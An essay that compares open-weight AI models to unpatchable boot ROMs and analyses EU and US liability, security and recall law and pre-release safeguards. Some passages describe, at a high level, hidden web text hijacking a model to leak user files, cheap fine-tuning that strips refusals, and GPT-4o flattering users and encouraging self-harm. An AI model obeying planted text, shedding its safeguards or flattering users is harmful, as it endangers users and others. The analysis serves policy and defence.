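In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas announced HC1, a chip whose circuits hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. This makes the chip more like a boot ROM than any downloaded model is. An ordinary AI chip spends much of its time and energy fetching weights from memory. HC1 avoids this, and Taalas reported a speed of about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single user. Neither the owner nor Taalas can change the built-in weights once the chip is made. To offer a different model, Taalas alters two layers of the chip's wiring and manufactures new chips, much as Raspberry Pi did to correct its boot ROM.

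Part of the model's behaviour stays adjustable. The owner can change how much text it considers at once and can load low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights kept in rewritable memory. If *W* is a fixed grid of weights in one part of the model and *x* is the data entering it, the output without an adapter is *Wx*. With an adapter, it is

*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*,

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller grids that the owner supplies. In a model of this size, *W* might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter might use 16 rows for *A* and 16 columns for *B*, which comes to 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

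Even an adapter that small can noticeably change how a model behaves. If somebody found a fault in Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas could distribute an adapter that reduced it, which Nvidia could not do for the boot ROM in a Switch. But an owner could decline that adapter, or load one that weakened the model's safeguards. To block unauthorized adapters, a chip would have to check each adapter's signature before loading it, as a boot ROM does with start-up software.

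## What the law asks of makers who cannot update

From December 2027, a company that sells a chip like Taalas's HC1 in the European Union will have to handle the chip's security flaws for at least five years, while a company that publishes the same weights as a free download may have no such duty. The EU's recent laws on product security, compensation for injuries and general-purpose AI models can all hold makers responsible after a sale, but legislators wrote them mostly with updatable products in mind.

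### Security duties for code that nobody can change

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and its main obligations follow on 11 December 2027 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, July 2026). Medical devices have separate EU rules.

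Under the Act, a manufacturer may not sell a product with a known vulnerability that an adversary could exploit in practice. It must design the product so that security updates can fix flaws, and it must deal with flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. This support period should be longer for products that people keep longer, and the Act's preamble gives microprocessors as an example.

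A read-only boot ROM cannot satisfy the update requirement by itself. But a manufacturer may set aside a design requirement that is incompatible with the nature of its product if it justifies this in the technical documentation. It must then address any remaining risk another way, such as by warning users or limiting the product to trusted environments. Apple could reasonably explain that a rewritable boot ROM would be less secure, and that the rest of an iPhone's software can be updated.

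Nvidia would have had more trouble with the Tegra X1. The Act calls for products with few routes of attack and mechanisms to limit the damage from an exploit. The Tegra boot ROM handled USB requests from anyone and lacked the usual defences against memory errors. Nvidia could have argued that memory was scarce, but it would have had to write that argument down before selling the chip. Nintendo would have had a separate duty to check the components it bought.

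The Act applies to each unit sold, not just to the design. This matters when someone finds a flaw in a product still on sale, as the iPhone 8 was when checkm8 appeared. Under the Act, Apple would probably have had to stop supplying that phone in the EU or show that the flaw was not exploitable in practice, which is difficult when a working exploit is online.

The Act is less definite about units already sold. A manufacturer must "address and remediate" flaws in relation to the risk they pose, and must correct, withdraw or recall a product that does not comply "as appropriate". These duties probably would not have forced Nintendo to replace 15 million consoles, because the Tegra flaw put few of their owners in danger. Cisco's conference units were at greater risk, so the Act might have required an update like the one that disabled their recovery mode.

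A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other corrective measure becoming available. Under the Act, a mitigating measure also starts the 14 days, so a maker that can offer only a workaround still has to file a final report. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take. These rules already apply to older products, including flawed iPhones and Switches bought years ago.

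However, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. People who hack their own Switch would not trigger a report. Police who unlock a seized iPhone under a warrant presumably wouldn't either, even without the owner's permission.

### Whether published weights are software

HC1 is hardware, so the Act should cover it if its expected use involves a connection to a device or network. Downloadable weights are a harder case because the Act defines software as consisting of "computer code". A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says computer code generally means machine code or source code, both of which are instructions. Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations, so on this reading they look more like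 data.

A developer could not confidently rely on that distinction, because many developers publish weights with a program that runs them, and a court might treat the whole package as software. If another company builds the weights into an app and sells it, the app is certainly a product, and that company is responsible for the security of everything in it.

Even if weights are software, the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it excludes free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise. Software counts as free and open-source only if the maker shares the source code and lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software. The Apache licence on the largest WizardLM-2 model gives all these permissions. Meta's licence appears not to qualify because it bans military use. Developers who publish weights but withhold their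 training code may also not qualify, depending on what counts as a model's source code.

A company can monetise software without charging for it. The Act's preamble gives as examples offering a platform through which the maker sells other services, and requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Moonshot gives away weights and sells access to the same models on its servers, and it is unclear whether the paid service makes the free download commercial. A university that publishes a model and sells nothing is very likely exempt. A website like Hugging Face does not become a supplier merely by hosting the files.

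If the Act did apply, a developer might be able to comply without updating any old copies. When a software maker releases a substantially changed version, it may fix flaws in only that version, as long as existing users can get the new version free and don't have to pay to adapt their equipment. A corrected model of the same size would normally meet that condition, but a much larger one that required users to buy a new graphics card would not.

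The start date also applies differently to downloads and hardware. According to the draft guidance, all copies of a downloadable program count as placed on the market when the maker first offers it. A model first published in November 2027 would therefore be exempt from most of the Act, even if someone downloaded it in 2035, unless the developer substantially modified it. A console built in 2028 would have to comply even if its design dated from 2017.

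Finally, the Act deals with cybersecurity, which is only part of what can go wrong with a model. Its definition of a vulnerability fits well when hidden text on a web page can make a model reveal its user's files. But the Act does little about a model that explains how to make a poison when asked, because nobody has attacked the user's system.

### An injury from a downloaded model

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Liability does not depend on negligence. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an injured person has to show only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

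Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in February 2027, with a program for running them, and also sells access to the model on its servers. A woman downloads the model and in June asks it how much of a painkiller she can safely take. It misplaces a decimal point and tells her a dose ten times too high. She takes it and suffers liver damage. The company had noticed the fault in March and published corrected weights in April, but she was still using her February copy.

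The Directive covers software, including AI systems, but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The company would say its model's answer was also advice, while the woman would compare the model to a faulty dosage calculator. Her comparison seems better, because her complaint is about how the software works, not an opinion somebody published.

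She would then have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A clear warning against using it for medical questions would help the company, since courts consider how a maker presents its product, but the warning would not necessarily defeat her claim.

A court normally judges a product as it was when the maker placed it on the market. If the maker keeps control after that, the court judges the product as it was when that control ended. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can provide software updates.

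The fault was already in the weights when the company published them. The company could argue that it lost control in February, because it had no way to change the woman's copy, but it would still be liable for that fault. The April correction would not help, because the original product was defective when the company released it.

The woman might argue instead that the company kept control, since it published new weights. The company would then also be liable for missing safety updates. But it had supplied one, and the Directive's preamble says a maker should not be liable for a missing update when the owner fails to install one it supplied. She could still claim for the original fault, although a court might reduce her compensation if she had carelessly ignored a warning to update.

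Whether the maker still controls a model matters more for dangers that appear after release. Suppose the February model had been safe, but in 2028 somebody discovered a new kind of hidden instruction that made it send its user's private files to strangers. A company that still controlled the model would have to respond or risk liability, while one that had lost control could say the model was as safe as anyone could expect when it was published. A maker can therefore reduce its later liability by giving up the ability to update. The Cyber Resilience Act removes that incentive for most products by requiring them to be updatable, but it may not do so for weights.

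The company might also try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence is narrow because it depends on what anyone could have found, not on how hard the company looked, and ordinary tests would reveal that a model misplaces decimal points in doses. The company could not rely on a licence that disclaims all responsibility either, because under the Directive a maker cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

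The woman would have an unusual advantage in proving her case because her copy of the model would be unchanged since the day of the injury. An expert could ask it the same question hundreds of times and count the dangerous answers. If she had used the company's servers, the company might have replaced the version she used before the case reached court.

Her case would be weaker if somebody else had fine-tuned and republished the model, and the fine-tuning had caused the mistake. According to EUbusiness, a person who modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control should be liable. But the Directive's definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence lets anyone modify the model, so the woman could argue that the original developer is responsible for every altered version. Courts will probably require something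 closer to approval of a particular change, since otherwise one company would be liable for thousands of models it had never seen.

A harder case arises when someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it to injure another person. The developer would say that the model was safe when it left the company. The victim would reply that it was already defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove. If a court agreed with the victim, the developer could not reduce its liability by pointing to the wrongdoer's part in the injury. But it is unclear whether people are entitled to expect safeguards that resist removal, since developers do not yet know how to build them reliably.

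The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A hobbyist who publishes a model without charging or collecting personal data should therefore be safe from these claims. If a company builds that model into a paid health app, the company is liable for the app's defects and cannot pass the claim back to the hobbyist under the Directive. The company in the earlier example sells access to its own model, so it could not count on the exemption.

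The new rules probably do not cover models already in circulation, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If courts treat later downloads the way the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act does, these models will stay under the 1985 directive, which did not expressly mention software.

The Product Liability Directive would also have done little for most owners in the hardware cases. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not the lost value of the defective product itself. A Switch owner could not use it to demand a corrected console, and Intel's replacement of the Pentium would still have been voluntary.

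### What the Commission can recall

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can request a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

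Open models have a partial exemption. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence, with information about the model's architecture and use, can skip much of the technical documentation. It must still follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, and it remains subject to the Commission's Article 93 powers.

The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's chip, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

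6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>

calculations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and comes out at about 3.6 times the threshold. The developer of a model above the line must test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. OpenAI missed that extension with gpt-oss by three days.

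Someone who removes a model's safeguards is unlikely to take on these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a safeguard takes far less than that.

The AI Act defines a recall for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but not for the models inside them. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. If this applied to a downloaded model, the developer could close the download page, warn known users, ask websites to remove their copies and stop offering the model on its own servers. None of this would disable a copy on somebody's computer, as the withdrawals of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. But the definition covers measures that aim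 at a result, so a developer that did everything it could would presumably have complied, however many copies remained.

The Commission's power is therefore most useful before the weights are public. If Moonshot was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro in the EU during the twelve days before it released the weights, the Commission could in principle have evaluated the model and asked Moonshot to hold the weights back. Twelve days is a short time, but the British and American institutes took only a week to publish a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. The Commission may also hear about the largest models earlier, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

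### The United States

US federal law requires makers of new connected medical devices to provide updates, but Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable framework specifically governed open-weight models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not give the state the power to recall a model.

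State law mostly governs compensation for injuries, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company ran that chatbot itself, so the ruling offers little guidance on a developer's liability for weights it has released.

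### Whether strict duties would end open release

A developer that gives away weights earns nothing from each download, cannot see how people use the model and cannot correct their copies. If it were liable for every resulting injury, it might reasonably decide to keep its next model on its own servers. That could be a considerable loss for researchers and small companies, which depend on models they can study and adapt. This concern led European legislators to exempt non-commercial open-source software from both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive.

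Compensation for ordinary injuries may cost less than the argument implies. Suppose 5 million people download a model and one in a million suffers an injury that requires €500,000 in compensation. The expected cost is €2.5 million, or 50 cents per download. A large company could pay that from its other business, and a university that sells nothing would probably be exempt. But a small company that sells a little hosted access to support a free model could have serious difficulty paying.

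Rare disasters are a stronger reason to doubt strict liability. If someone used an altered model to cause thousands of deaths, no payment would undo the harm, and the claims could exceed the value of the company that published the original model. An insurer might refuse to cover such a risk. Liability beyond the company's value would also add little deterrence, because the company could not lose more than it has.

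Legislators could instead require checks before release. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This duty has a limited cost that the developer knows in advance, and it applies while the developer can still change the model or cancel the release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already partly follows this approach. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

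OpenAI tested gpt-oss by maliciously fine-tuning it and then published the model, which shows that a demanding check is compatible with open release. But the test was voluntary. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous, so voluntary checks do not protect the public from the least careful developer.

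A legal duty would have weaknesses too. A regulator might accept a superficial test, or a developer might publish from a country without the rule. Testing also wouldn't compensate people injured by faults that careful testers missed. It makes sense for companies that build open models into paid products to be liable for those injuries. They choose what the model is used for, can charge customers enough to cover the risk, and can still update their own software when they learn of a fault.

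## Where model weights resemble a boot ROM and where they do not

A company that builds an open model into a health app wants the model to behave safely, while someone who downloads the same model to plan a cyberattack wants the opposite. Owners of flawed hardware were divided in much the same way, and this explains much of why some protections worked and others didn't.

| Case | Who could exploit the flaw | Access needed | Did the holder want protection? | What the maker could still do | Where the fix landed |
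|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | Mostly the owner | Console and cable | Often not | Update later software, ban consoles online | New consoles |
| Cisco conference units (same chip) | Any visitor to the room | Unit and cable | Yes | Turn off recovery mode | Units already in use |
| iPhone (checkm8, usbliter8) | Police, border agencies, thieves, some owners | Phone and cable | Mostly yes | Strengthen later software | New phones, and partly iOS 14 |
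| Xbox One (2013) | The owner | Console and glitching equipment | No | Trust that model less online | Later consoles |
| RP2350 | Anyone with a product containing it | Chip and laboratory equipment, some of it cheap | Depended on the product | Recommend safer settings | The A4 chip |
| Pentium | Nobody (the chip made errors by itself) | None | Yes | Replace the chip | Replacement chips and updated programs |
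| Abbott heart implants | Someone nearby | Radio equipment | Yes | Update the implant in a clinic | About a quarter of active devices |
| Medtronic pumps | Someone nearby | Radio equipment | Mostly yes | Offer a different pump | Other pumps |
| EDK II firmware | Someone who can reach the machine as it starts | Network | Yes | Publish corrected code | Servers whose operators install it |
| Open-weight model that gives harmful help | The person running it | A downloaded copy | No | Publish a safer model | Later models |
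| Open-weight model that hidden text can hijack | Whoever writes the text | None to the model itself | Yes | Publish corrected weights | Copies whose holders switch |

### Who has to apply the protection

Cisco's customers had good reason to accept the update that turned off recovery mode. Many Switch owners wanted to use the same flaw, so they avoided updates that got in their way. A compensating control usually needs somebody to install it and leave it on. Holders will do that when they want the protection, but not when the control is meant to restrain them.

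Cable and Black, who both worked on open-source security at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, make the same distinction for AI models in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. They separate harms that the person running a model wants to cause, such as a cyberattack, from harms that this person wants to avoid, such as a security hole in a model that a power company uses. They think the unwanted harms are easier to prevent and deserve more attention than they get. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also describes the unwanted harms as easier to prevent.

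The hardware record supports this view, but it also suggests that willing holders don't always install a fix. Most patients with Abbott implants went without the update, even though they wanted their implants to work. The fix for their bedside monitors reached nearly everyone because the company installed it remotely. A developer can't remotely update a downloaded model, so even well-meaning holders of a faulty model will probably often go without the fix, as the patients did.

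The holder is also not always the person harmed. If a clinic's model recommends a dangerous dose, the patient suffers. The clinic may care a great deal about that, or mainly about being sued. Making companies liable for the models they build into products gives the less conscientious ones a reason to want protection too.

### Sorting the measures

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews what developers and others can do about these risks. Most of the measures look different depending on what the person holding the weights wants. The table also lists defences in the outside world, which the review does not cover.

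| Measure | Holder who wants protection | Holder who wants harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Filters supplied with the model | Keeps them on | Leaves them off |
| Training the model to refuse | Benefits, but may weaken it by accident | Removes it cheaply |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training data | Loses little, if the filtering is precise | Has to put the knowledge back |
| A safer replacement model | Can switch | Keeps the old copy |
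| Removal from hosting sites | May learn that something is wrong | Has to look elsewhere |
| Audits and staged release | Gets a better-tested model | May never get the weights |
| Defences in the outside world | Benefits like everyone else | Cannot turn them off |

The UK AI Security Institute still recommends supplying filters with a model, because they prevent accidents, stop some unsophisticated misuse and give companies something to build into their own products.

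Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising against a hostile holder, who can't switch on knowledge that the model never acquired. The closest hardware equivalent is leaving an unnecessary feature out of a boot ROM. In research with Oxford University and EleutherAI, a non-profit group, the Institute found that filtering the data was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as adding defences after training, and hardly reduced the model's general performance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also discarded many harmless documents.

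A defence ten times stronger than a weak one may still be weak. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable material to train on, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

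People who have a model's weights can quickly add what its developer left out, as happened with Evo, a model trained on DNA. The NTIA report quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which noted that within a month of Evo's release somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease and are useful in gene therapy, so the example is not evidence of harm, but the same method could be tried on more dangerous viruses.

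Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove material on an entire field of science. Removing examples of toxic language or a narrow scientific topic has done much less. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge, and Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro are not encouraging.

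The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls removing models from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, most of whom depend on someone else's work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary people to run. Team Xecuter did much the same for the Switch with its $60 dongle. If a site quickly deletes altered models, each would-be user has to strip the safeguards themselves, which many can't do.

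However, Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and say the sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on tracing harmful models, since prevention alone isn't reliable once weights are public.

Audits and staged release happen before anyone outside the developer has the weights, so they do not depend on the holder. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the *Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes releasing its GLM-5.3 model this way in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then others could use it through Z.AI's servers. Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. Moonshot followed a similar order with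 Kimi K3.1 Pro but had promised a date in advance.

Defences outside the model are run by people who want them to work. A hospital that patches its servers is protecting itself, and nothing an attacker does to a model can undo the patch. Cable and Black think the best defence against hacking, with or without AI, is software built to resist the most common kinds of flaw. For biological threats, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of DNA suppliers screening their orders, but finds such efforts "uneven and largely untested". Outside defences also cost money, and the people who pay for them may have gained nothing from the model's release.

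### Copying, running and ageing

Most boot ROM attacks, such as checkm8 on iPhones, give an attacker control of one device at a time and require physical access to it. Someone who downloads a model that is good at hacking can use it against any number of people, including people who have never used AI. A phone owner can escape checkm8 by buying a newer phone, but replacing your own model doesn't protect you from someone else's. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes a dangerous model much worse than a flawed chip.

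Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one is expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting the rest of the server. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth. People who can't afford the hardware can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. A hosting company can filter requests and close accounts, so it has some of the power that Nintendo had over consoles that went online.

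Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. That seems right for now, but the hardware needed to run a given model will become cheaper while its weights stay the same. Ordinary users can already run smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues note that one small version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

Flawed devices also disappear as consoles break, people replace their phones, and pacemaker batteries run down. A model file does not wear out, and one surviving copy is enough to make a million more. Instead, better models replace older ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap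 had been six to ten months. At that pace, an attacker has little reason to choose a two-year-old model.

The old model remains as capable as ever, but its hacking ability matters less over time because people gradually fix the flaws it can exploit. The human body can't be patched like software, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would stay dangerous for much longer.

Permanence also benefits honest users. The Institute points out that they can rely on an open model as a base because its provider can't change or withdraw it. A hospital that has spent months testing one version can keep using that version.

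### Repairing a model

Nobody can repair an ordinary boot ROM. MITRE's catalogue of common security weaknesses lists unpatchable ROM code as a weakness in itself. MITRE recommends designing chips to accept patches, although some of the code has to stay unpatchable.

The holder of a model can change any of its weights. In an article for IBM, Zax imagines a bank whose model confuses the bank's product with a rival's similarly named one 1% of the time. The bank gives examples of the error to a tool, vLLM-Hook, which identifies the internal connections that seem responsible and applies a correction. This is a vendor's description of how the fix should work, but it shows an option that no Switch owner had, because the console's boot ROM could not be changed after manufacture.

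People who hold a model's weights can't repair everything. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that users can't change a model's basic design without the training data. They may have to ask the original developer for help with deeper faults, much as they would with a closed model, and may have to redo their own changes whenever they move to a newer version.

A flaw in a popular model can spread as the one in EDK II did, because many companies may build on the same weights. Each company has to learn of the fix and decide whether to adopt it. The ability to repair a model is therefore most useful to a company with competent engineers and a reason to look for problems.

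### Faults and abilities

The Tegra boot ROM violated the USB standard, and Nvidia could correct that in later chips without making them worse at anything. A model that writes a working exploit, however, may be doing what its training in programming taught it to do. In that case there is no mistake to correct, and a developer who tries to remove the ability may also remove something that honest programmers want.

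How far this is true may depend on the subject. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions to use. A model learns these from particular documents and may not be able to infer them through general reasoning, so a developer could leave those documents out of the training data with little effect on ordinary use. The company calls this an open question, but the filtering results in biology fit the suggestion fairly well.

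If the company is right, the knowledge needed to make a new virus may be easier to leave out of a model than hacking ability, which is difficult to separate from ordinary programming. But a new virus would be much harder to defend against than hacking, because people can patch the software that attackers would target.

### Thirty times the exposure

Permanence makes checking before release more valuable, and a simple illustration gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose somebody discovers the same flaw in two products. The maker of one fixes it after 60 days, while the other stays exposed for five years. If every day of exposure is equally dangerous, the permanent flaw does

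(5 × 365) / 60 ≈ 30

times as much harm. A test that catches the flaw before release is then worth about thirty times as much to the maker of the permanent product. If it was worth paying €10,000 for the test on the updatable product, it would be worth paying up to about €300,000 on the other.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

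The figure of thirty assumes that everyone installs the fix on day 60. If only a share *u* of holders install it, and the rest stay exposed for five years, the average exposure in days is

60*u* + 1,825(1 − *u*).

When 90% of devices get the fix, the average exposure is about 237 days, and a permanent flaw leaves devices exposed only about eight times as long. When 25% do, as with Abbott's implants, the average is 1,384 days and the ratio falls to 1.3. A product whose updates hardly anyone installs is almost as exposed as one that can't be updated, so its maker should test the product almost as carefully.

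The danger may also change over time. If it halved every six months, perhaps because attackers moved on to newer models, most of the harm from both products would come early, and the ratio would be about 5. If it started at zero and rose steadily as attackers learned to use the flaw, the ratio would be about thirty squared, or more than 900. Neither pattern is guaranteed, since the Xbox One's boot ROM resisted attack for twelve years and then was broken when hardly anyone had a reason to attack it.

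Some tests, such as searching for wordings that get around a model's refusals, have little value however long the model lasts, because an attacker can remove the refusals anyway. A check that is worth thirty times as much also does not justify thirty times as much testing, because the first week usually finds more flaws than the thirtieth.

The figure of thirty is not reliable enough to use in a budget. But under any of these assumptions, a permanent flaw stays exposed at least as long as a fixable one, and under most of them much longer. That is enough to justify more checking for an open-weight model than the same developer would do for a model on its own servers.

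### Help for defenders

Supporters of open models might object that all this leaves out the protection openness provides. Cable and Black say that security experts debated for decades whether to publish tools useful for both attack and defence, and mostly concluded that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers tend to get hold of such tools anyway. With an open model, a company can also check its own secret code for flaws without sending it to anyone else.

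Thinking Machines notes that the team that won a US government contest for automatically finding and fixing software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the purpose. It also notes that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are largely because they could study open weights. This presumably also helped people who wanted to remove the refusals.

Anthropic disputed the general claim in July 2026, after many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. It said that attackers were at least as likely to benefit as defenders. Its main example was that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in raising such doubts, just as Thinking Machines has an interest in dismissing them. But Anthropic opposed a ban on open models and asked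 for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

In the hardware cases, knowledge of a flaw helped those who could act on it, such as Cisco, much more than those who could only be careful, such as people with old Medtronic pumps. Software falls between these cases, because maintainers can fix flaws but AI models now find them much faster. For now, wider access to such models may therefore help attackers more than it would if fixes were quick. This could change as AI gets better at writing and testing repairs, although hospitals and server operators would still have to install them.

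Outsiders may also find fewer faults than people expect, even when they can look for them. Programmers could read the faulty EDK II code for 18 years. Nobel and colleagues add that outsiders who do notice a fault in a model often can't tell where it came from, because the developer has not published the training data.

### Counting only added risk

Another objection is that a new model should be judged only by the danger it adds to what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described broad agreement on this approach. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier models, because the company could do so little after release.

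Thinking Machines used it for its two Inkling models in 2026. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations test Inkling, and made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. To its credit, it considered whether the models would be easier to use or customise for harm, rather than relying on similar capability alone.

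This reasoning is fairly persuasive about people who want harmful help, because another tool changes little if they already have an equally good one. It is much less persuasive about holders who want protection. In 2018, one more flawed Switch made almost no difference to piracy, because 15 million were already in circulation, but one more flawed conference unit did matter to the company that bought it. In the same way, a model that hidden text can hijack endangers each new company that installs it, so its developer can't excuse the fault by pointing out that competitors' models have it too.

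Even for deliberate misuse, the comparison lets danger build up over successive releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns, and one careless release raises the baseline for every later developer. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the whole trend and judge each release partly by how much harm society could currently withstand. They also want stricter limits for open models than for equally capable closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still step in.
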